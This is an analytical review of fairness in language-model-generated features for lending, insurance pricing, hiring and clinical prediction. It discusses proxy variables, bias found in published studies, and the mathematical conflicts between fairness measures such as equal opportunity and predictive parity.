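The bank had recorded each borrower's ethnicity, postcode and marital status, but the paper's main results contain no breakdown by group. The researchers selected columns by statistical criteria, which removed ethnicity and postcode but kept age, marital status and citizenship category. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) found that marital status was the most influential demographic proxy in the credit models it examined, even though those models satisfied every formal fairness condition in the study.

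### Turning credit records into text

Credit bureaus store a person's borrowing history as coded records, and lenders usually buy ready-made features computed from them. *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works from the raw records instead. Most of the team worked at Wealthsimple, a Canadian financial company. The system translates the codes into a plain-English "credit story", and FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, converts the story into a long list of numbers. The system also computes the shortest, longest and average time since the dates in the record, such as the date an account was opened. A neural network then predicts whether a new credit card will be written off or at least 90 days overdue within 18 months.

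On data on about a million Canadians, the system came within 3.63% of the AUC of the credit bureau's own score, which was about 0.8. Its main attraction is that it saves the lender the cost of buying the bureau's features. Shamsi and colleagues report no fairness test, and an auditor would find it hard to check for bias by reading the features, because FinBERT produces numbers without names.

Age is the attribute to check first, although this is an inference rather than a finding. The time since a person opened their oldest account reveals something about their age. The outcome may too, because lenders write off accounts for reasons other than missed payments, and the paper gives death as an example. Some older customers may therefore be counted as defaulters because they died, and the model could learn this pattern from the dates it has.

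*LendNova* also provides some evidence of industrial use, since it refers to a commercial deployment and omits cost figures for that reason. But its data come from credit card applications before September 2018, and it doesn't state that the system decides applications today.

### The same applicant in a different format

A language model that scores applicants one by one needs each row of the table as text, which can be written in many ways. JSON gives "age: 32, sex: female", GReaT gives "age is 32, sex is female", and LIFT gives a full sentence, such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested whether the format matters by having ten open models predict loan outcomes for applicants in Ghana, Germany and the United States. The study measured the models' decisions and generated no features, but a lender that uses a model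 to score job titles row by row also has to choose a format.

The GReaT and LIFT data formats tended to produce more accurate predictions but wider gaps between men and women. Adding a few example applicants to the prompt improved performance by 4.9% to 59.6%. With eight examples, however, the equal opportunity difference exceeded 0.10 for some formats in the Ghanaian data, even though the researchers had balanced the examples by gender. Without examples, none of the ten models beat a simple logistic regression when the data were in JSON.

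Some of the equal opportunity differences for JSON without examples were as follows. Positive values mean a disadvantage for women.

| | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FinMA-7B-full | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Azime and colleagues highlight the gap of 0.16 for FinMA, a model fine-tuned on financial tasks, and warn that such models could amplify historical gender bias. That conclusion is risky, because random guessing, shown in the first row of the table, treats men and women alike by design but had gaps more than twice as large. The German test set had only 200 people, so a gap of 0.16 could easily be noise. The gaps of zero are not reassuring either, because many of the models gave nearly everyone the same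 answer, and approving everyone produces no gap even if the model is biased.

Another problem with the Ghanaian data is that they record whether a bank granted the loan, while the prompt was about whether the applicant was likely to repay. The data come from a study of gender discrimination by banks. If the banks did turn down qualified women, the data contain label bias, and a model that repeats the banks' decisions looks fair by this measure.

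In the American data, an attribution analysis suggested that the models relied heavily on the loan's ID number. Azime and colleagues consider their attribution results inconclusive, but removing ID columns from a prompt has no downside. The lender could also write a sample of applicants in two formats with different punctuation and generate "stable occupation" from each. If an applicant's value changes with the format, the feature is measuring something other than their job.

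Studies of language models' credit decisions also disagree about who is at a disadvantage. *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 was less favourable to women on a fraud dataset. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no significant difference in a model's mortgage approvals between applicants with typically White and typically Black names. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) reports the result stated in its title. Its credit prompt describes applicants with identical finances, including an income of $50,000 and a credit score of 680, and varies only their race, gender, age, citizenship and education. An auditor who tests only for familiar stereotypes could miss a bias in the other direction.

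### Vehicles, occupations and postcodes in insurance

There is less evidence about insurance. Burning Cost, a practitioner's blog on insurance pricing, describes three ways a language model could introduce proxies into a pricing model. The blog gives no measurements, so the mechanisms below rest on plausible reasoning.

A motor insurer may have 3,000 codes for vehicle models and ask a language model to score each one for "driver risk". The language model was trained on car reviews and forum discussions, which describe a car's typical owners as well as its engine, so the score may reflect the age, sex or ethnicity that people associate with a brand. How much this matters depends on what else is in the pricing model. Burning Cost's example model already includes the driver's age, so a vehicle score that reflects age would add little new information. The example model doesn't include sex or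 ethnicity, so the score could act as a partial proxy for them.

Occupations raise a similar problem, with even less data to correct mistakes. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers in 10,000 occupations, and one customer in ten makes a claim each year. Each occupation then averages ten customers and one claim a year. A language model might place an occupation in too high a risk band because of its associations with poverty or an ethnic group. With so few claims, the occupation would probably stay there, like the home care workers on the lender's list.

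The third route is an *interaction*, a term that lets the effect of one variable depend on another. Language models can suggest interactions for analysts to test, and Burning Cost's example combines postcode with vehicle age. Many pricing models multiply factors. A base premium of £500 with factors of 1.2 for the postcode and 1.1 for an older car comes to £660. An interaction could add a factor of 1.15 for older cars in that postcode only, raising the premium to £759. If most of the older cars there belong to members of one ethnic group, that group pays most of the surcharge.

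According to Burning Cost, Britain's financial regulator has explicitly called postcode a proxy for ethnicity. An analyst might hesitate to add a second postcode factor but accept "postcode × vehicle age" because it seems to describe the car. Language models are likely to suggest such features, since combining two columns was among the operations GPT-4o-mini used most often in an experiment by Küken and colleagues. The experiment doesn't show that these features increase ethnic differences in premiums.

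### When a predictive feature is a proxy

An insurer might answer that it checks every feature against claims, and keeps only those that predict them. Burning Cost replies that this establishes a correlation in historical data and nothing more. An example from the invented lender makes the point more precisely. Suppose a language model rates each applicant's employer as "high" or "low" in reputation, and the ratings turn out like this:

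| | Rated high | Of whom repay | Rated low | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Group B | 100 | 70 (70%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Total | 500 | 390 (78%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Overall, people with highly rated employers repay 6 percentage points more often, but the rating makes no difference within each group. It predicts repayment only because most people with a high rating are in group A, which repays more often.

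Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. Let Z be 1 for a high rating and 0 for a low one, and let G be 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Suppose the probability of repayment is

a + b·Z + c·G.

If the lender leaves out G, the apparent effect of Z becomes

b + c·d,

where d is the share of group A among people with Z = 1 minus its share among people with Z = 0. Here b is 0, c is 0.10 and d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives the 6 points. The lender has removed group membership from the model, and the employer rating has brought part of it back. The 100 people in group B whose employers have a high rating benefit from this, and the 100 people in group A with a low rating lose, though neither rating says anything about their own risk.

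"Stable occupation", by contrast, gets almost none of its predictive power from group membership. The repayment rate is 45.0 percentage points higher for applicants with a "yes" than for those with a "no", and the gap is 45.4 points when applicants are compared only with others in their own group. The feature still gives some information about which group an applicant belongs to, since 80% of A and only 55% of B have a "yes".

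The lender therefore has a good reply to the charge that "stable occupation" is merely a proxy. Applicants with a "yes" have a 90% chance of repaying in group A and 89% in group B, so the lender treats people with nearly the same risk alike. Without the feature, it would lend to more people who default, and other customers would cover the losses. An insurer can make the same case for a vehicle score that predicts claims among drivers of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Pricing a real difference in risk is also lawful in many places, although the conditions vary by country and product.

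I find this reply convincing for the column as a whole, but not decisive. Refusing everyone with a "no" denies loans to 30% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 10% in group A, and people can reasonably disagree about whether better predictions justify that. The reply fails for the home care workers, who have a "no" even though 85% of them would repay. The lender would have to defend the list occupation by occupation, at least where it has enough borrowers to do so.

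The same distinction complicates the evidence from real credit markets. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Fuster and colleagues in which machine-learning credit models predicted more accurately on average than traditional ones but produced larger racial disparities. The paper suggests that proxies among the additional features may contribute to the disparities. But a feature like "stable occupation" also raises accuracy and widens the gap between groups, even though little of its predictive power comes from its link to group membership. The overall accuracy and disparity results can't distinguish between these explanations.

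Comparing applicants within groups can show whether a feature predicts risk on its own or only as a proxy for group membership, provided that the lender knows who belongs to which group. Many insurers don't record ethnicity, and Burning Cost suggests estimating it from names and also using neighbourhood deprivation as a proxy. Such estimates put some people in the wrong group, so part of the difference between the actual groups will remain within each estimated group. A feature that works only as a proxy can therefore still appear to predict risk on its own.

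## Generated features in hiring and healthcare

Lenders can usually use data such as income and debts, but an employer's main evidence about an applicant is often a document the applicant wrote. Hospitals also record much of their patient information in text, such as nursing notes and discharge summaries. Few fairness studies in hiring and healthcare tested features generated from such documents. Most measured either a model's judgments about people or text that a model wrote for others to read, so their results apply only partly to generated features.

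### From a résumé to features

Hiring software usually starts by parsing the résumé. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati et al., 2025) describes a parser that removes the name, location and phone number, splits the rest into sections such as experience and education, and extracts a list of skills. The skills it took from a data scientist's résumé included "Python", "Tableau" and "Risk Models". A downstream model can use each skill as a yes/no feature. A language model can also compare the whole résumé with the job description and return a *fit score*, for example from 1 to 100, or write a short summary for a recruiter or another model.

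Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested summaries and a kind of fit score. They gave six language models résumés that were identical except for the first name and, in some versions, activities that hinted at race or gender. They compared the summaries on five measures, including reading ease and how positive the language was. Up to 20% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference when the race changed, but at most 3% did when the gender changed. These percentages are shares of statistical tests, each covering many résumés, not shares of applicants who got a worse summary.

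For the fit score, four embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers, ranked the résumés by their similarity to a job posting. When the researchers changed the race or gender that the first name suggested, an average of 46% of the top five résumés dropped out of the top five. Harmless edits, such as using another name from the same group or adding a few typos, sometimes moved the rankings about as much, so the 46% figure alone doesn't show strong discrimination. The favoured group also varied by model. White women most often came top with Cohere's model, and White men with Mistral's.

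An auditor who only swaps names between groups could therefore mistake ordinary instability for racial bias. The auditor can avoid this by also making harmless edits and comparing the two effects. In a generated feature, the instability is itself a problem, because the downstream model receives a number that depends partly on typos. In this study, the ranking determined who reached the next stage, while the summaries were only material for a later decision.

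### What anonymous résumés still reveal

Deleting the name from a résumé hides little about the applicant's ethnicity or gender if the résumé still lists languages and hobbies. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how much these details reveal in Singapore. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a nameless résumé for each of 100 real job descriptions. The researchers then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One version for a Malay man lists the martial art silat and crowd control at a mosque. Each job had 41 résumés with the same qualifications, the original plus five versions for each of the eight groups, for a total of 4,100.

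Language models identified a résumé's intended ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997, and its intended gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980. Gemini 3 Flash still scored about 0.97 on ethnicity when languages were the only detail left, but languages did not help with gender. Adding activities raised the F1 score for gender from 0.47 to 0.77, volunteering raised it to 0.86, and hobbies raised it to 0.98. The 32 people who tried the same task did about as well as the models. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so most real résumés probably reveal less.

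The experiment doesn't show that deleting languages from a résumé would hide ethnicity, because the researchers always removed languages last and never tested what the other details reveal about ethnicity on their own. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name*. They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and produced 620 versions, all of which listed English as the only language. From activities and interests alone, open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters identified the intended background (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, and their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were faintest.

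Hints about someone's background are harder to remove than a field because they can appear in any sentence. A generated feature such as "leadership experience" could reflect some of that background if the language model scores experience on a temple committee differently from experience on a rugby team. Neither study tested features of this kind.

### Do the models act on what they infer?

A model that can tell which group an applicant belongs to may still treat everyone alike, so Tan and colleagues had 18 models evaluate the résumés in two ways. In the first, a model compared each résumé with the version that had no personal details, with ties allowed. In the second, it scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. The gap between the best- and worst-rated groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons and 6.3 points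 in the top scores. Chinese men most often ranked first, while Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank last.

Some of the added details could matter to an employer, since membership of a robotics club may indicate technical skill. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with four models and résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often with all four models, and the gap between the best and worst group ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. None of the job descriptions required a language, but Mandarin may still be useful at work in a country where about three quarters of the people are Chinese, so this result isn't clear evidence of bias either.

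Tan and colleagues also tested whether models become fairer when they have to explain their reasoning in two or three sentences before giving a verdict or score. The average gap rose to 7.2 points in both settings, and they warn that explanations may amplify bias. The evidence for that is weak, because the gap shrank for nine models and grew for nine in the comparisons, and shrank for eight and grew for ten in the scoring. An explanation may help an auditor, as the "Usefulness" comments in CAAFE can, but there is little reason to expect it to make a score fairer.

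### When the answer format creates the gap

Chen and Xiao ran 41,717 paired comparisons to measure how much such results depend on test design. When they did not allow ties, the models selected minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, equivalent to about 28 wins against 72 in a head-to-head contest. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American employment law, so an auditor would normally report 0.39 as severe discrimination. But when the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

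Chen and Xiao therefore attribute the ratio to the answer format rather than to bias. When choosing between equal candidates, the models mostly chose the one presented first. They also favoured résumés that listed personal interests over those that didn't, and neutral interests over those associated with any ethnic group.

This explanation seems incomplete. If every pair appears in both orders, a model that always picks the first candidate selects each group 50% of the time, so position alone can't produce a ratio of 0.39. An Anglo applicant's list of interests is also no more complete than a Chinese applicant's. The models may have a weak preference for the Anglo content that affects their choice only when they can't declare a tie. An employer with one vacancy and two equal candidates can't declare a tie either. Still, the experiment shows that an auditor who reports a selection ratio should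 always state whether the model could answer "equal".

The critique doesn't overturn the results from Singapore, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and showed each pair of résumés in both orders. Their data do show a preference for fuller résumés. In occupations with a balance of men and women, the résumés for all four ethnic groups beat the version without personal details, with win rates from 58% for Indian applicants to 65% for Chinese applicants (counting a tie as half a win). But that preference can't explain the difference between the groups, because every group's résumés had the extra section.

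For generated features, the scores matter more than the pairwise verdicts, because a downstream model can take a score as input. Chen and Xiao found that scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 on average. A difference this small would barely affect most downstream models. It could matter more if the employer interviews only the top scorers, because then a single point can decide who gets an interview. In both studies, however, no other model used the verdict or score.

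### Names that leave a trace after deletion

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) is the hiring study closest to feature generation, because the language model's output goes to another model. The researchers combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from Chemistree, a German job-matching company, with 40 names. Half of the names were male and half female, and half were German and half Turkish. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several sizes of Qwen 3 then wrote a German résumé for each combination.

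Next, the researchers deleted the names and neutralised gendered nouns, for example by changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the remaining words whether the original name was male or female. It reached an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini's résumés, 0.92 for Gemini's and 0.75 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's.

The most reliable clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which all three models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used a gendered word for a specialist, which the researchers had replaced with the combined form "Fach-mann/-frau", and Gemini more often used *Profi* ("pro"). The neutralisation had merged the male and female forms but left *Fachkraft* as a separate word, so the choice between them still revealed gender. The names' ethnicity was almost undetectable,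 with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54.

The researchers had assigned the names, so the profiles contained no information about which name went with them, and the trace could only have come from the name in the prompt. An employer should therefore delete the name before a language model reads the application, because features generated with the name present may carry a trace of it even if it is deleted later. The invented lender should likewise send only job titles, which are all the model needs to generate "stable occupation."

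Leininger and colleagues measured whether another model could recover gender, not whether it would use gender to reject anyone. The model might do so if it learned from past decisions that favoured men, a form of label bias. In that case, *Fachkraft* could lower a woman's score, and a person reading the résumé would find nothing wrong with the word.

### A vendor's comparison with its own model

Anzenberg and colleagues all worked at Eightfold.ai, which developed Match Score, a model trained on hiring data. They compared Match Score with nine general language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. All the models received résumés with personal details masked. The researchers counted outcomes such as an on-site interview, a job offer or a hire as successes.

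The researchers calculated what share of each group scored at or above the median, and divided the lowest group's share by the highest group's. A ratio of 1 therefore means equal treatment in this sense. Some of the results were:

| Model | AUC | Ratio by gender | Ratio by race | Ratio by race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
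| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

GPT-4o treated men and women almost identically but had a considerable gap by race, so auditing one attribute isn't enough. Among Asian candidates, 77% scored above the threshold, compared with 59% of Native American candidates. The ratio between these rates is about 0.77, with a wide margin of error, from about 0.70 to 0.85.

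The comparison favours Match Score. Eightfold trained its model for this task, while the language models received only a prompt. The test data came from the company's own bias audit. If recruiters saw the Match Score when they decided whom to interview, the recorded outcomes would partly reflect the score, inflating its AUC. The ratios don't account for qualifications, so they can't show whether equally suitable people got equal scores.

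Even so, all nine language models had a race ratio of 0.81 or lower on real résumés without names, so masking didn't make the scores equal. In this experiment, the score served as the decision. An employer could instead have a language model extract only the skills and let a model like Match Score weight them. That would be feature generation, and we can't tell from these results whether it would narrow the gaps.

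### Facts and ratings from clinical notes

The case for generated features is stronger in healthcare, because some important facts exist only in text. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, explain that clinicians record patients' social circumstances more often in notes than in the structured record. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, fine-tuned language models found 93.8% of the patients who had problems with things like housing, transport or employment, while diagnosis codes captured 2.0%.

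The extracted facts are generated features, and a hospital could add them directly to a model that predicts who needs help. But adding words for race or gender to the text changed ChatGPT's answers more often than it changed the fine-tuned models' answers. These words don't affect whether a patient has a place to live, so if the answer to that question changes when they are added, at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

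Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Paging Dr. GPT*, tested generated features more directly. They used the records of 14,011 patients who had left a cardiac intensive care unit alive, from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. GPT-4o-mini read each discharge summary and rated the patient's risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health from 1 to 100. A logistic regression then predicted what happened to the patients, using 70 features from the structured record with or without these three ratings. The results by sex were as follows:

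| Outcome | Women's AUC: record only | Women's AUC: with ratings | Men's AUC: record only | Men's AUC: with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 1 year | 0.823 | 0.871 | 0.826 | 0.891 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.824 | 0.867 | 0.850 | 0.890 |
| Readmission within 90 days | 0.638 | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.734 |

Predictions improved for both sexes, and for both patients under 65 and those aged 65 or over, though not equally. For predictions of death within a year, the gap between men and women grew from 0.003 to 0.020. Comparing the groups by sex and by age for each of the three outcomes gives six gaps, of which three widened and three narrowed.

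Higher AUCs within each group don't guarantee fair decisions. Suppose that GPT-4o-mini rated every woman's risk 10 points too low. The women's order and AUC would stay the same, but a programme that accepts patients with a rating of 60 or more would miss women who should have scored between 60 and 69. The logistic regression can correct such an error if the patient's sex is one of its inputs, as it was here. A hospital that removed sex to make the model fairer would lose this correction. To find this kind of error, an auditor has to compare predicted with actual deaths in each group.

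### Race and gender in the wording of notes

Anderson and colleagues didn't test for differences by race, and they state that MIMIC contains no data on race. But *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) reports results by race on MIMIC-IV, so such a test seems possible. Asian patients fared worst on both of that study's fairness measures with most of the models. Those models predicted patients' risk directly, so the result doesn't show that the three ratings would have the same problem.

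*Write It Like You See It* (2022) found that models could infer patients' race from nursing notes even after researchers had removed explicit racial terms. Among married women, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, while "family members" appeared in the notes of 14% of White patients and 22% of Black patients. When 42 physicians tried to infer race from the notes, they had little success and often admitted that they were guessing. A language model's rating based on such notes could therefore depend on race in a way that a doctor checking it wouldn't notice.

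Summaries can introduce differences that weren't in the notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people in London and created a version of each with the gender changed. Google's Gemma wrote more about physical and mental health in the men's summaries and more often played down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Both were small models from 2024, so the result is mainly a reason to test the model one plans to use.

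Rickman's study examined text written for care workers, not decisions about care. But if a downstream model calculated a feature such as "level of need" from Gemma's summaries, a woman could get a lower value than a man with the same record. An auditor who checked only whether the summaries sound equally positive could be misled, because Gemma's summaries were more negative about men, and in social care a negative description can help a person get support.

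Generated code can also perform unequally across groups without using race or gender. In *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension* (2025), GPT-4o wrote and revised a program that identifies patients whose high blood pressure resists treatment. The final program used neither race nor gender, but its accuracy differed across groups, and some of its inputs were associated with both attributes. A hospital could use the program's result as a feature, but it couldn't tell from reading the code how well the program works for each group.

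### Social signals in conversations

In *SocialLM*, Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to extract features from what patients and doctors say to each other. They divided recordings of 91 visits into three-minute segments and had three language models judge 20 signals, such as whether the doctor was warm or hurried. Experts had already rated the same segments. The labels were meant as feedback for doctors and no care decision in the study depended on them, but a model that predicts, say, whether a patient will return could use them as features.

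The models' accuracy differed between White and non-White patients. Averaged over all the models and prompts, the gap was 23.5 percentage points for the doctor's hurriedness and 13 for the doctor's irritation. For patients' empathy, the models were 11 points more accurate with non-White patients. But only 17 of the 91 visits involved non-White patients, and some signals never occurred in those visits, so the largest gaps may be due to the small sample.

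The models' labels also differed by race. With the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, the share of segments labelled as showing a signal differed by more than a fifth between the groups for six signals. The two smaller models showed no such disparities, but their average accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and random guesses would also show no disparity. Even Llama's best prompt averaged only 59% accuracy, and a feature with this much error is of little use to a downstream model.

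Bedmutha and colleagues improved on this by combining the models and weighting each by the patient's race and the stage of the visit. Average accuracy rose to 66%, compared with 61% for the best single model on each signal. The method needs to know each patient's race, and its weights for non-White patients come from the same 17 visits.

### Summaries of social workers' notes

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* combined a table of data on 471 homeless people with summaries of outreach workers' notes to predict the best type of housing each person would reach, from none to a permanent home. A language model summarised the notes, and a fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters made the prediction. The summaries were generated inputs, but the model that used them was also a language model rather than a conventional classifier.

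The researchers measured how far each group's rate of correct predictions for an outcome was from the overall rate. They also tried adding a line to the prompt that stressed the most predictive column, the best housing a client had reached before 2019:

| Input to the 70-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Table, past housing stressed | 69.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 |
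| Table and summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Table and summaries, past housing stressed | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.470 |

Summaries narrowed the gaps but slightly reduced accuracy. Stressing past housing undid the benefit and nearly quintupled the largest gap. One plausible reason is that people had unequal access to housing in the past. A generated feature that condenses a person's history into one prominent number could cause the same problem.

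The second row makes this explanation less certain, because the same emphasis narrowed the gaps when there were no summaries. The numbers may also be very noisy. The researchers tested on 15% of clients, about 71 people, and men outnumbered women roughly four to one. With about 14 women spread over four housing outcomes, a different prediction for one or two of them could move a gap by tens of percentage points. The agency would need to repeat the test on many random splits before relying on summaries to make predictions fairer. It could also extract individual facts from the notes and add them to the audit's conventional model, a random forest that used only the table and reached 61.2% accuracy.

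## Choosing fairness measures and the legal tests behind them

Some of the studies in hiring and healthcare compared how often each group got a good score, while others compared AUCs or shares of correct predictions. An auditor has to choose between these measures because the same feature can look fair by some and unfair by others.

### What the common measures ask of a feature

Let G be a person's group, Y the true outcome (1 if the person would repay) and D the decision (1 if it is favourable). P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of a favourable decision for someone in group A. An auditor can apply the measures to a yes/no feature by treating "yes" as the favourable decision, which is how the invented lender uses "stable occupation".

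The *demographic parity difference* is

P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B).

The *demographic parity ratio* divides the lower of these two rates by the higher. A feature satisfies both measures when its value is "yes" equally often in each group, whether or not the groups repay equally often.

The *equal opportunity difference* looks only at people who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

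Each term is a group's *true-positive rate*, so the feature must identify good borrowers equally well in both groups. *Equalised odds* also requires equal *false-positive rates*, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), so defaulters in each group must be equally likely to be classed as good borrowers. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed both measures in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

*Predictive parity* turns the question around and starts from the decision:

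P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

This probability is the *precision*, and equal precision means that a "yes" is right equally often in each group. The *subgroup AUC gap* is AUC_A − AUC_B, where each AUC compares repayers only with defaulters from their own group. It suits features with many values, such as a fit score from 1 to 100. For a yes/no feature, a group's AUC is (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2.

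If the lender approves everyone with a "stable occupation", the results are as follows:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 55% | 25 points (ratio 0.69) |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| False-positive rate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.009 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The feature nearly satisfies predictive parity and has no AUC gap, but it fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. The lender's defence that a "yes" means nearly the same risk in both groups relies on predictive parity. The objection that the lender refuses a larger share of good borrowers in B than in A relies on equal opportunity.

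The two measures that the feature passes, predictive parity and AUC, also fail to detect its known mistake, the "no" for 40 home care workers in group B. Changing their value to "yes" raises B's approval rate to 63%, its true-positive rate to 0.80 and its false-positive rate to 0.24, which improves all three failed measures. But B's precision falls to 0.886, slightly further from A's, and an AUC gap of 0.03 appears in B's favour. An auditor who used only these two measures would therefore prefer the uncorrected list.

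The lender's previous policy also matters. When the lender approved everyone, it satisfied equalised odds but failed predictive parity, because 80% of approved applicants repaid in A and 70% in B. In a model with many inputs, other features may widen or offset the gaps in one of them. The lender should therefore compute the measures on its final decisions, with and without the generated feature.

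*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues defined in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), concerns individuals rather than group averages. For a feature Z and a person with recorded features x in group g, it requires

P(Z_{G←A} = z | X = x, G = g) = P(Z_{G←B} = z | X = x, G = g)

for every value z. The subscript G←A means "if this person had belonged to group A", with everything that follows from group membership changed as well. A home care worker in group B might have had different schooling and a different job if she had grown up in A. Whether her "stable occupation" value would change depends on a causal model of how group membership affects jobs, and the lender's table can't supply one. Swapping the name or group in a prompt is a much weaker test. "Stable occupation" passes it automatically, since the language model sees only job titles.

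### Why the measures conflict

The groups' different repayment rates make some of these conflicts unavoidable. Let p be a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who would repay. Write TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates and PPV for the precision. In a group of N people, the lender approves TPR · p · N repayers. For each of them it also approves (1 − PPV) / PPV defaulters, by the definition of precision. Dividing the approved defaulters by all (1 − p) · N defaulters in the group gives

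FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova derived this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). The first factor is 4 in group A (0.8 / 0.2) and 2.33 in group B (0.7 / 0.3). If both groups have the same precision and true-positive rate, their false-positive rates must therefore differ.

Suppose the lender found a better feature for group B, with a precision of 0.90 and a true-positive rate of 0.90, both the same as in group A. It would approve 315 repayers and 35 defaulters in B, a false-positive rate of 0.23 compared with 0.40 in A. To equalise the false-positive rates too, it would have to approve 25 more defaulters in B, which would reduce precision there to 0.84. The lender could equalise all three measures only if the groups had equal base rates or if it used a feature that led it to approve no defaulters. A language model can't meet either condition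 by writing a better feature.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. The first is *calibration*, which means that in every group, 70% of the people given a score of 70% have the outcome, and likewise for other scores. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who don't have it do too. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if one of those cases approximately holds.

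Both papers followed a dispute over Compas, an American risk score for criminal defendants. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among people who didn't reoffend, Compas had rated 45% of Black defendants but 23% of White defendants as higher risk. The company behind the score replied that its ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be right because they relied on different measures.

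Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds as well, though often less severely. If the true-positive and false-positive rates are equal across groups, the gap in approval rates is

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

If both groups had A's rates of 0.90 and 0.40, the gap would be 5 points. The lender's actual gap is 25 points, so the difference in repayment rates can't justify most of it.

Unequal base rates are common. In all seven datasets that Ceccon and colleagues used, the advantaged group had the higher rate of favourable outcomes. In German credit, 73% of people over 25 counted as good risks, compared with 58% of younger people. In a set of chest X-rays, the rates were 41% for men and 40% for women, close enough that the measures would hardly conflict. Label bias may have produced part of the difference in these recorded rates.

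### Choosing by the harm at stake

In lending, the main harm is usually refusing someone who would repay, so equal opportunity is the natural first choice. The false-positive rate also matters, since a loan that someone can't repay leaves them with debts and a worse credit record. Unlike the invented lender, a real one never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can estimate true-positive rates by approving a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, or by checking refused applicants' later records with other lenders, but both methods are imperfect.

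Faulty records can also distort the measures in opposite directions. In the earlier example of label bias, 70 of B's 350 repayers are recorded as having defaulted. Measured against those records, B's true-positive rate is still 0.70, but its precision appears to be 0.71 instead of 0.89. Its false-positive rate appears to be 0.36, so the gap in false-positive rates nearly disappears. Demographic parity is the only group measure in the table that doesn't use outcomes, so faulty outcome records can't distort it.

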